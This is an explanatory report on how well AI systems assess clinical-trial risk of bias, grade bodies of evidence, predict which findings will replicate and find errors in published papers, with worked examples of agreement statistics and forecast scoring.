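Models often give a different rating when they assess the same trial again. When Nyrhi and colleagues repeated their RoB 2 assessments, κ between a model's first and second ratings ranged from 0.34 for DeepSeek to 0.52 for Gemini and Grok. GPT-4o repeated its overall rating for 75% of the trials in the test by Rose and colleagues. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average agreement across questions and domains was 85%, but agreement on the overall rating for the effect of assignment was below 70%. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, report 89% agreement for OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 29 trials, though they counted "some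 concerns" and "high" as the same answer.

The most recent and most demanding check is *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026), which ran GPT-5-mini five times on 128 observational studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. All five runs gave the same rating in 62% of assessments. Using the most common of the five answers had little effect on accuracy.

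The rating of a trial such as Larkfield could therefore depend on which run the reviewer kept. Repeating the assessment at least exposes the doubtful cases, but it cannot show that the stable ratings are right, since a program that rated every trial "low" would also be consistent.

### otto-SR and the score of 0.98

A team led by Christian Cao at the University of Toronto built otto-SR, a chain of language models that screens papers, extracts their data and rates their risk of bias. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, first posted in June 2025, reports the team's tests. In screening, otto-SR found 96.7% of the studies that belonged in five reviews, while graduate-level researchers found 81.7%. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the researchers.

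The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's journal. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. In the updated analyses, two results became statistically significant and a third stopped being significant. The team originally said that the work took two days. The current abstract gives no time and adds that two people reviewed every discrepancy, so the work involved more than running the system. The updates relied on otto-SR's screening and extraction, so they are not evidence that it can grade.

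A separate test of grading covered 345 studies from 12 reviews and found agreement on RoB 2 of 0.98, measured with Gwet's AC2. This result can't be compared directly with the 0.06 to 0.13 that Nyrhi and colleagues found a few months earlier, because their figures are κ values.

Both statistics correct for chance agreement with the same formula, but they estimate that agreement differently. Suppose two raters each rate 90 of 100 trials at low risk of bias and 10 at high risk. They agree on 84 trials, so they must both have rated 82 low and two high.

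- **κ** assumes that raters who guessed would still rate 90% of trials low. They would agree by luck on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of them. The result is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.
- **Gwet's coefficient** estimates chance agreement, for two categories, as 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The result is (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.80.

Gwet's formula assumes that when nearly all trials get the same rating, most were probably easy to rate, so luck explains little of the agreement. With κ, the same pattern means that more of the agreement is attributed to luck. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, chose AC2 because κ can be misleadingly low when one category dominates. That is a fair reason, but AC2 can be misleadingly high for someone who mainly wants to find the bad trials. In the example, each rater rated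 ten trials as high-risk, but only two trials were on both lists.

With more than two categories, AC2 also gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. On the four-level scale that Vidor and colleagues used, two ratings one step apart counted as 83% agreement.

The PFAS study shows how far κ and AC2 can diverge on real data. The human reviewers' consensus was "low" for 924 of 1,007 assessments. GPT-5-mini gave the same rating as the consensus 64.5% of the time, with a κ of 0.20 and an AC2 of 0.88. The two human reviewers agreed with each other 81.2% of the time, with a κ of 0.14 and an AC2 of 0.96. The model scored slightly better than the human reviewers on κ but worse on AC2 and percentage agreement.

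The choice of statistic does not fully explain otto-SR's lead. Nyrhi and colleagues also calculated AC2 for their RoB 2 ratings and got 0.17 to 0.45. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, o3 reached an AC2 of 0.33 with the panel and 0.15 with the original reviewers. The panel members reached only 0.71 with one another on the overall rating. Otto-SR's score of 0.98 is far above all of these.

A different mix of trials or pooling the ratings for separate domains could raise AC2. Gandhi and colleagues found AC2 values of 0.56 to 0.87 within domains, but no more than 0.46 between any two of their three sources on the overall rating.

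The scores also depend on the reference standard. The other tests scored models against the reviews' published ratings. Cao's team first put the published ratings through blinded adjudication, then scored otto-SR against the result. Adjudication can correct mistakes, but it can also favour the system if the adjudicators look mainly at trials where the system and the original reviewers differ. Every decision for the system then turns a disagreement into an agreement, while mistakes that both made stay in the standard.

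The team compared otto-SR directly with human researchers in screening and extraction, but not in rating risk of bias. Outsiders cannot easily make that comparison themselves because, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system had not been publicly released as of 2026. The 0.98 is a good reason to test otto-SR independently, but too weak a basis for accepting its ratings without checking them.

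### Is the model wrong, or is the standard unreliable?

A model may score low against published ratings because it misjudged the trials or because the ratings are too inconsistent to serve as a standard. In *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, a letter about the Claude 2 study, Sahu (2026) emphasises the second possibility, citing the κ of 0.16 among experienced human raters.

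If unreliable standards were the whole explanation, a model should agree with a human team about as well as another human team does. The three sets of ratings collected by Gandhi and colleagues allow a rough check:

| Pair | Same overall rating | κ | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers and panel | 54% | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| o3 and panel | 46% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| o3 and original reviewers | 36% | 0.14 | 0.15 |

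The people agreed poorly with each other, and o3 agreed with them somewhat less. With only 50 trials, the intervals around these κ values overlap, so o3 may not be worse than the people. Even if it were as good as a second human team, much of its shortfall from perfect agreement would remain.

The models' ratings also differed from the human ratings mostly in one direction, whereas random inconsistency should push them in both. o3 rated seven trials high that the original reviewers had rated low, and rated none low that they had rated high. In the PFAS study, GPT-5-mini was stricter than the human consensus in 33% of assessments and more lenient in 3%.

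But a stricter grade is not necessarily wrong. Gandhi's panel was also stricter than the original reviewers, who may have been too generous. The four extreme disagreements between o3 and the panel split evenly. The instructions may also have made o3 stricter. Gandhi and colleagues told it to rely strictly on what each paper reported, whereas the RoB 2 guidance lets human raters fill some gaps from context. A model following that instruction will mark down badly reported trials that a person might excuse.

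Lai and colleagues sorted 74 disagreements between o3-mini-high and Cochrane teams. In 19, the model and the Cochrane team had drawn different information from the paper. In the other 55, they had the same key facts but judged them differently, so rereading the paper may not settle who was right.

Some mistakes were clearly the model's. Huang, Lai and colleagues describe a paper whose authors said they had generated the random order with Microsoft Excel's RAND function. Claude quoted that sentence and then answered "no information" to the question about randomisation. It also misread how many patients had entered and completed trials, which led to errors in its later answers about missing data.

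The human ratings contained plain mistakes as well. Lai and colleagues found a typographical error in one trial's Cochrane ratings. When they corrected it, the model's accuracy on one domain in the second run fell from 83% to 79%, because its answer had happened to match the typo. Two of the 50 original overall ratings listed by Gandhi and colleagues break RoB 2's rule that the overall rating can be no better than the worst domain. In one, the reviewers rated a domain at high risk of bias and the trial as a whole at low risk.

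Both explanations are partly right. The factual errors and the changes between runs are model failures by any standard. In most of the remaining disagreements, the published rating is one defensible opinion, so differing from it does not show that the model is wrong. To separate the two kinds of disagreement on a larger scale, testers need human answers to the signalling questions, but many reviews do not publish those answers. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) provides 8,954 of them, covering 521 trials in children.

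Vidor and colleagues point out that even perfect agreement would not show whether the ratings detect bias. One of the 29 trials in the study by Lai and colleagues was later retracted. Over two runs, the model had matched Cochrane on nine of ten domain ratings for that trial, and those matches counted towards its accuracy. None of these studies checked whether trials that a model marks down report exaggerated effects, which would be a more direct test. Schulz and colleagues ran such a test on human ratings in 1995.

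### Grading a whole body of evidence

Guideline panels need a grade for all the evidence on an outcome, and researchers have tested fewer systems on that task. Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt with EvidenceGRADEr, a classifier described in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* and trained on 13,440 graded bodies of evidence from Cochrane reviews. It had an F1 score of 0.5 when choosing among GRADE's four levels. The F1 score combines the share of flagged problems that are real with the share of real problems found, and a perfect system scores 1. The classifier's inputs included the reviews' conclusions, which people normally write after grading the evidence, so it had information that a system grading new evidence would not normally have.

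In identifying reasons for lowering a grade, the classifier scored 0.78 for risk of bias and 0.75 for imprecision, but only 0.3 to 0.4 for inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias. Šuster and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to how rare those problems were in the training data.

A later system called URSE calculates grades with an algorithm based on an adapted version of GRADE. In *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025), its developers compared it with human graders on 115 Cochrane reviews, and the grades matched 63.2% of the time (κ = 0.44). In some reviews, human graders agree with each other about as often. In *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, a study of acupuncture for swallowing problems after a stroke, two reviewers graded 162 outcomes and agreed on 68.5% before discussing them (weighted κ = 0.46).

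URSE was 97% accurate on imprecision, 90% on heterogeneity (how much results vary between trials) and 73% on risk of bias. The first two are largely arithmetic, because URSE assesses imprecision from the number of participants and heterogeneity from a statistic called I². I² estimates how much of the variation between trials goes beyond chance:

Q = Σ Wᵢ × (Yᵢ − pooled effect)², and I² = (Q − (number of trials − 1)) / Q

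The three pelorine trials found reductions of 10, 2 and 0 mmHg. The pooled effect is 7 mmHg, Q is 6.9 and I² is 71%. Any program can calculate these statistics, but GRADE lowers certainty only for unexplained variation, and deciding whether variation is explained takes knowledge of the patients and the drug. If Larkfield's patients started with much higher blood pressure, for example, the drug may have had more to reduce, and the variation may not count against the evidence.

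Indirectness depends even more on context. Results from trials of people in their fifties may not apply to a guideline for people over eighty. That depends on how older bodies handle the drug and what other drugs these patients take, which the trial results do not show. Even imprecision depends partly on the smallest benefit that would matter to patients. URSE's developers conclude that full automation would be premature because GRADE relies on judgement and context.

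### Written rules and free judgement

The GRADE Working Group is building its own tool, GRADErater, which applies written decision rules for each reason to lower a grade (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026, *AI-enabled GRADE*). The developers drew the rules from official GRADE guidance, and GRADE experts validated them. A first version is online, and the developers are evaluating its rules and interface before they seek the group's formal approval. They plan to add generative AI features later. The article sets out principles and methods and does not report how often the tool agrees with human graders.

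A written rule behaves differently from a language model that someone simply asks for a grade. For example, a rule might lower the certainty by one level if trials at high risk of bias supply more than half the weight in a meta-analysis. The Larkfield trial supplies two thirds of the weight for pelorine, so if a reviewer has rated it at high risk, the rule lowers the grade every time. A critic can also see which threshold to dispute.

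A language model may give a different answer on the next run. It will also supply reasons, but Adam and colleagues warn that these are generated text and not a reliable account of how the model reached its rating. But the model can take account of circumstances that a rule's designers did not foresee. A rule also needs someone to supply its inputs, such as the risk-of-bias rating, and a badly chosen threshold will distort every review that uses it.

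RoB 2 already has written rules for turning answers into ratings, so researchers have been able to compare the two approaches. Huang, Tang and colleagues asked models to answer the signalling questions and also to rate each domain directly. The models were nearly always able to work out the overall rating from the domain ratings. They had much more trouble getting from their answers to a domain rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, followed the rules through a whole assessment only 45% of the time. (Not every departure is a mistake, since raters may override the algorithm.)

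When the researchers instead applied Cochrane's rules to the models' own answers, accuracy on domain ratings rose from 68% to 71% for Gemini and from 61% to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stayed at 55% for GPT 5.1. These gains are uncertain because, in another analysis in the same paper, cases where only the direct rating was right outnumber those where only the rules were right.

Huang, Lai and colleagues found a larger gain in one domain, deviations from the intended treatment, when the question was the effect of adhering to that treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct ratings matched those of the study's human reviewers 55% of the time, and applying the RoB 2 algorithm to its answers raised this to 95%. For the same trials, accuracy on the overall ratings rose from 70% to 90%, though all of those trials were at high risk of bias. In most other domains the algorithm made little or no difference.

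Rules can therefore correct a model's wrong conclusion only if the model answered the questions about the paper correctly. Even with the rules applied, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings differed from the human ratings on 29% of domains.

A grade also doesn't determine what a panel should advise. In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, researchers had language models draft a guideline on repairing hernias beside a stoma, a surgical opening in the abdomen. The drafts differed from the human panel's guideline mainly where the evidence was of very low certainty. In those areas, the panel preferred to stay neutral, while the AI-assisted version tended to make a conditional recommendation.

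## Can AI systems predict which findings will replicate?

Automated systems can now predict replication somewhat better than guessing, but not well enough to settle whether a particular finding is sound. Three systems built for a US government programme failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. In a later public competition, newer systems did better than chance, but their accuracy fell when the organisers moved to another field. These tests compared predictions with the results of new studies, not with expert opinion.

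### A credit score for science

The government programme was SCORE, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded from 2019. Adam Russell, then a programme manager there, wanted a kind of credit score for research. The New York Times (2026) reports that he imagined people could use it to say that one finding could support a policy while another "might make for a book in the airport".

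The SCORE programme sampled 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. People and machines forecast which of the papers' claims would replicate, and other teams tested some of the claims on new data. The results appeared in April 2026. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 164 of the papers and succeeded for 49.3% of them by the programme's main definition. Under 12 other definitions of success, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Some forecasts will therefore appear wrong because of faults in the replication.

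Two projects collected human forecasts. In Replication Markets, participants traded contracts that paid out according to whether a claim replicated, and the organisers treated the final price as the probability of replication. The repliCATS project held structured group discussions of each claim, then combined the participants' estimates mathematically.

*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) gives success rates of 76% for the markets and 78% for repliCATS, which are each method's best results. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports a median of 73% for the markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). The study checked the forecasts against only 37 replications, so the two best results differ by a single claim.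 On a larger set of 132 replications, the experts were right about three-quarters of the time, according to The New York Times.

### Three automated systems

Earlier research had made automation look promising. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained a statistical model on past replications. In a preregistered test on new replications, the model correctly predicted the outcomes of 71%, making it about as accurate as prediction markets among scientists. Its useful inputs were simple, such as the sample size, the effect size and whether the claim concerned the effect of one variable or an interaction between two.

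SCORE tested three systems. Synthetic Markets, from Pennsylvania State University, replaced human traders with programs. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, describe a market of this kind. Software first turns each claim into 41 features, which cover its statistics, authors, journal and funding. Each trading program represents a past study whose replication outcome is known. If that study replicated, the program buys "will replicate" contracts on new claims that resemble it closely enough; if it failed, the program buys "will not replicate" contracts. Each purchase moves the price according to a standard formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule:

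price of "will replicate" = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "will replicate" and "will not replicate" contracts sold, and a larger b makes the price move more slowly. If b is 10 and traders have bought eight more "will replicate" than "will not replicate" contracts, the price is 0.69. During training, programs that make a profit stay in the market and produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

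The University of Southern California built the second system, MACROSCORE, and TwoSix Technologies built the third, A+. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) lists the other methods the project used, which include models based on interpretable features of a paper, knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts that a program can reason over) and software that breaks a text into its arguments.

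The systems' scores had roughly the same spread as human judgements, but claims that replicated did not reliably get higher scores than claims that failed. One likely reason is that replication outcomes were scarce, so the teams designed their systems to predict what experts would think of a claim rather than whether it would replicate. A system that imitates experts repeats their errors and adds its own. For example, if it matches the experts on 80% of claims, the experts are right on 75%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the system will be right on only 65%.

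### How to score a forecast

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong about a single claim, so researchers usually score a whole set of forecasts. The **Brier score** is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where a successful replication counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

Brier score = Σ(forecast − outcome)² / number of claims

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25. In this invented example, three forecasters judge the same three claims:

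| Claim | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders raise clinic attendance | Replicated (1) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Rhyming slogans seem truer | Failed (0) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Green rooms make people generous | Failed (0) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.14** | **0.22** | **0.57** |

Forecaster A's squared gaps are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.14.

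Forecaster B is perfectly **calibrated**, meaning that B's forecasts match the observed replication rate, which was one claim in three. But B cannot tell which claims will replicate, and beats a score of 0.25 just by knowing how often claims replicate in general.

Forecaster C has perfect **discrimination**, which means giving higher scores to claims that replicate than to claims that fail. But C's probabilities are far too high, so anyone who took them literally would trust all three claims. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and both of SCORE's human methods had a median of 0.76.

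### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched a competition for automated forecasts of replication, with money from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. Teams could use any automated method, including language models. They received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). For each new claim, they got its text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect).

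| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132, from SCORE | 130, from SCORE | 41, on health behaviour |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate, top fifth of forecasts | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom fifth of forecasts | | 33% | 29% |

The organisers' Center for Open Science post reports that all 15 teams beat 0.25 in round 2, while their preprint, *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, reports that "nearly all" models did. Both can be true, because the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* rules allowed each team up to three sets of forecasts. The post counts only each team's best set, while the preprint apparently counts the weaker sets too. Picking the best set after the outcomes are known slightly overstates the performance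 a user could expect, since the user would have to choose a model beforehand.

Performance improved modestly between the first two rounds, with the median AUC rising from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. People did better in SCORE, though on a different and smaller set of claims. The teams had an advantage in round 2 because the organisers had given them the outcomes from round 1. Those outcomes came from the same programme as the new claims, so some of what the models learned may have been specific to SCORE.

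### What a score of 0.20 would allow

The Center for Open Science wants models to achieve Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction a workable answer to the shortage of reviewers. Earlier prediction markets among scientists were about that accurate. Gordon (2019) pooled four of them, covering 103 replications, and found a Brier score of 0.192.

Suppose a funder has 100 claims, half of which would replicate. A well-calibrated model gives 50 of them a score of 0.72 and the other 50 a score of 0.28. Its Brier score is 0.20. Of the claims that would replicate, 36 are in the high-scoring group and 14 are in the low-scoring group, so 14 of the high-scoring claims would fail to replicate.

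These scores would help a funder decide what to check first. If it could afford 50 replications, it would find 36 weak claims by testing the low-scoring group, compared with about 25 by choosing at random. But if it refused to fund any project that builds on a low-scoring claim, it would turn away 14 projects that build on sound claims, and it could not identify those 14 from the scores.

A different model could also score 0.20 by giving correct forecasts of 0 or 1 for 20 claims and forecasts of 0.5 for the other 80. The funder could safely act on the first 20 forecasts but would learn nothing from the rest. The funder therefore needs to know how often claims replicate at each forecast probability, as well as the overall score.

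Errors can also be more common among predictions of success than among predictions of failure. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) reports that, in the same 103 replications, the human markets were right about 28 of the 31 claims they predicted would fail but only 47 of the 72 they predicted would succeed, so a funder could have relied much more on the predictions of failure.

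### When a model meets another literature

In round 3 the claims came from a separate project, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. The models separated stronger from weaker claims almost as well as before, but their calibration got worse. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have anchored on the earlier success rates, which were higher.

That can explain only a small part of the decline. If an otherwise well-calibrated model sets every forecast nine points too high, its Brier score rises by 0.09², or about 0.008. This could raise a team's score from just under 0.25 to just over it, but several teams scored much worse. Claims with the highest forecasts replicated far less often than predicted, so the models were overconfident where users would be most inclined to trust them. Luck may also have played a part, since there were only 41 claims and a fifth of them is about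 eight.

The hazard applies to any model trained on one literature and used on another. A large sample might be a good sign in laboratory psychology, where some experiments are tiny, but carry little information in health surveys that all have thousands of participants. The model would still give studies higher scores for large samples, and its predictions would look as confident as before. Users can detect the problem only by running new replications in the new field. None of these tests covered drug trials, so a high score for Larkfield's pelorine trial would mean very little.

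In 2023, Youyou and colleagues trained a model on the text of 388 papers that other researchers had tried to replicate, then used it to estimate how likely more than 14,000 other psychology papers were to replicate. In *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, critics objected that the 14,000 papers came from very different journals and subfields than the training papers. Youyou's team had tested the model by training it on one subfield and applying it to another. The critics said this test could not show how the model would do on ordinary papers, because all the training papers had been prominent enough for somebody to replicate and most came from prestigious journals.

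In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos found duplicate papers in the model's training data and a correlation between the model's predictions and writing style, which has no effect on whether a result is true. An author could therefore raise a score by rewording the paper. Authors have little reason to do this until funders or journals use the scores, so tests on old papers cannot measure how much gaming would reduce a model's accuracy.

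AI Snake Oil doubted that machine learning could ever be good enough for important decisions about replicability. Round 2 is some evidence against this doubt, because every team found a signal in claims whose outcomes it had not seen. Round 3 supports the narrower worry about moving a system from one literature to another.

### Simpler and newer methods

Beating a constant answer of 0.5 is a weak test, because the p-value alone contains much of the available information. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, forecast replication from little more than the p-value. They estimated how large true effects tend to be in a field, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. They then averaged the chance of a successful replication over all the true effects that could have produced a given p-value.

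Even if the true effect behind a result with p = 0.05 were exactly as large as the estimate, a second study of the same size would reach significance only half the time. The true effect is usually smaller, because results often cross the threshold partly by chance. In experimental economics, Vu and Faridani estimate the chance of replication at one in four.

When they adjusted for the larger samples that replicators actually used, their method scored 0.216 on 70 findings, compared with 0.220 for markets of human experts (lower is better). This overall difference is tiny. Their method did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), worse in social science (0.217 against 0.190) and the same in psychology. But a simple calculation that matches a market of experts is a better benchmark for an AI system than a coin flip. The Challenge used different claims, so its scores cannot show whether any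 team would have met this benchmark.

Language models can also simulate a study's participants. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) used four models to generate plausible participant answers, then checked whether the original effect appeared. On 14 studies, nine of which had replicated, Mistral 7B had the best F1 score, 77%, and GPT-4o scored 67%. If F1 counts "replicates" as the positive class, predicting that every study would replicate would score 78%.

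Newer models may do much better. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a report that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on ForecastBench, a general forecasting test. The last round of the Challenge was due to close on 1 June 2026, so it did not test models released since then. Testing them is also harder now that SCORE's outcomes are public, because the answers may be in a model's training data. The Center for Open Science promised a fuller analysis of the Challenge for autumn 2026, but apparently had not published it by early December.

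### Markets that mix people and programs

People may know things about a field that are hard to extract from a paper, while programs can assess thousands of papers cheaply. Chakravorti and colleagues tried to combine these strengths. In April 2023, before the outcomes were public, 97 researchers traded alongside programs in 12-hour markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. In four fields, these mixed markets had a smaller average error than programs trading alone, but in marketing and education their error was larger.

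The programs were a weak benchmark, however. A group of reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, pointed out that the programs predicted "will replicate" for all 30 claims. The programs' prices stayed between 0.61 and 0.76. Since 17 of the claims replicated, the programs were right 17 times, while the mixed markets were right 16 times. The published prices give Brier scores of 0.249 for the programs and 0.246 for the mixed markets, hardly better than the 0.25 earned by answering 0.5 every time.

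In economics, sociology and psychology, people also traded without the programs. By the paper's own count, these human-only markets were right on 10 of 15 claims, while the mixed markets were right on seven. The programs may have pulled prices towards their usual answer. For one psychology claim that failed to replicate, the price was 0.17 in the human-only market and 0.57 in the mixed market.

Even the mixed markets' clearest win over people, in sociology, is doubtful, because each field had only five claims and one sociology entry may be wrong. The reviewers, who used several AI models to help them, noticed that the paper lists a human price of 0.23 for one claim but records the prediction as "will replicate". If the price should have been 0.77, the human error in sociology falls from 0.536 to 0.428, almost the same as the mixed market's 0.424.

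### One score for several properties

A more accurate forecast of replication would still measure only one kind of credibility. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared SCORE's measures with one another. The three correlations between replicability, reproducibility and robustness were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably inaccurate, because the researchers chose papers for robustness tests partly according to whether their results could be reproduced. Human and machine forecasts had a median correlation of 0.23 with actual replication. Other possible signs of credibility had a typical correlation of only 0.08 with the three measures.

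A single credit score would have to combine these properties, and the choice of weights could decide which papers score well. Education had the highest estimated replication rate of any field, 63%, but the lowest reproducibility rate, 25%. Economics had the lowest replication rate, 43%, and nearly the highest reproducibility rate, 70%. The estimates are uncertain, but shifting weight from replication to reproducibility would tend to move economics above education.

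How much weight to give replication and reproducibility depends on the decision. A ministry that wants to repeat a school programme in another region needs to know whether the effect will appear again, while an editor who suspects a calculation error needs to know whether the original data give the published result. A language model can help the editor by reanalysing those data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes models doing this for SCORE papers.

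## How well do AI systems find errors in published papers?

Programs that check a paper's arithmetic against a fixed rule are accurate but cover only a few kinds of mistake. Language models cover far more, but in spring 2025 the best of them missed most of the known errors in a set of published papers. By late 2026 the strongest systems found about 70% to 99% of the errors that testers had planted, depending on the test. Much less is known about how often these systems raise false alarms, which largely determines whether a reported error should be believed.

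### Checks that follow a fixed rule

Psychologists report most statistical tests in a standard format, which gives a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size) and a p-value. The first two numbers determine the p-value. A program called statcheck, by Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp, finds these results in a paper and recalculates each p-value.

Suppose the Larkfield paper also compares how well patients slept in the two groups, and reports t(222) = 1.80, p = 0.04. A t of 1.80 with 222 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.07. statcheck flags this as the more serious kind of inconsistency because the two p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the authors may have run a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted. That would halve the p-value to 0.04 and make the reported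 value correct. statcheck can allow for a one-sided test, but only if the paper mentions it.

Nuijten and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology*, ran the program statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that may have changed a conclusion about significance. A year later the group compared statcheck with checks done by hand. Its sensitivity was between 85% and 100% and its specificity between 96% and 100%, depending on the settings and on what counted as an error.

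Thomas Schmidt objected in a 2017 reply, *Statcheck does not work*, that the program overlooks results outside the standard format and flags p-values that authors have properly adjusted, for example because they ran many tests. Both objections are correct. The accuracy figures cover only the results that statcheck can read, and it misses roughly a third of those a person would find. Adjusted p-values do not match the test statistic printed beside them, so the dispute is partly about what a flag means. A flag is good evidence that the printed numbers are inconsistent, and weaker evidence that the authors made a mistake. The difference became important to many authors in 2016, when a researcher publicly posted statcheck reports on tens of thousands of papers.

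The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, needs only a mean and a sample size. If 25 nurses rate a training course in whole numbers from 1 to 7, their ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Larkfield's dizziness figure, 14.0% of 112 patients, fails the test for the same reason.

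The test gets weaker as samples grow. With 25 people, only 25 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so GRIM would catch about 75% of means that somebody typed at random. With 80 people it would catch 20%, and with 100 or more it would catch none. (Percentages with one decimal place are finer, which is why the test still works on Larkfield's 112 patients.)

Brown and Heathers could apply GRIM to 71 of 260 psychology articles, and 36 of these had at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, and all nine confirmed at least one reporting error. That is a very good record, although authors who refused to share their data may differ from those who agreed. GRIM flags can also have innocent explanations. If the 3.47 is an average across three questions per nurse, there are 75 ratings, and a total of 260 gives a mean of 3.47 after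 rounding.

### The black plastic utensils

In late 2024, news outlets around the world warned that black plastic kitchen utensils contained worrying levels of flame retardants linked to cancer. The paper behind the story estimated that a person could take in 34,700 nanograms of one such chemical a day. It compared this with a US safety limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, which is 420,000 for a 60-kilogram adult, but gave the limit as 42,000. This made the exposure look like 83% of the limit when it was 8%. The authors corrected the number but said their overall conclusion still held.

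Neither statcheck nor GRIM could have caught this slip, because it involved no p-value and no mean. According to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), researchers quickly showed that an AI model could have spotted it in seconds. Finding one already famous error is weak evidence that a model can find errors nobody has noticed, but the demonstration inspired two projects.

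The Black Spatula Project is an open group of volunteers who test models and prompts on papers, including ones with known errors. By early 2025 it had analysed about 500 papers. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reports that checking a paper with models such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 costs between 15 cents and several dollars, and that the false-alarm rate is around 10%.

YesNoError, which has its own cryptocurrency, went through more than 37,000 papers in two months and published many of its flags before anyone had checked them. It runs several programs on each paper in parallel, each looking for particular types of error, and a language model merges the results. ArnoldIT's *AI Checks Professors Work* (2025) quotes Nature's finding that YesNoError had measured its false positives on only about 100 mathematical errors.

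Neither project seems to have published an accuracy figure for a newer model. The Black Spatula Project's website still suggests that volunteers try o1 and Claude 3.5, which are now far behind the best models.

### Errors that authors had admitted

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT from real mistakes. They collected authors' explanations for withdrawing papers from the preprint server arXiv, and comments from PubPeer, a site where readers criticise published papers, often anonymously. They kept an error only if a reader could find it in the paper and the authors had acknowledged it. This left 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields; 59 of the errors had led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

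Ten models then read the papers, figures included, and listed every error they could find. Each did this eight times. OpenAI's o3 found 21.1% of the errors on average, and no other model found more than about 10%. o3 was strongest on equations and proofs, where it found 62.6% of the errors when given four attempts. It found none of the duplicated images, while GPT-4.1, which was much weaker overall, found 44.4% of them.

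Only 6.1% of the errors that o3 reported were on the list. This precision figure is probably too low, because Son and colleagues counted every reported error outside their list as a false alarm. They thought the papers were highly unlikely to contain other errors, but later counts suggest that small mistakes are very common in some fields. If a paper contained five small mistakes and one listed error, a perfect checker would report all six and score a precision of 17%.

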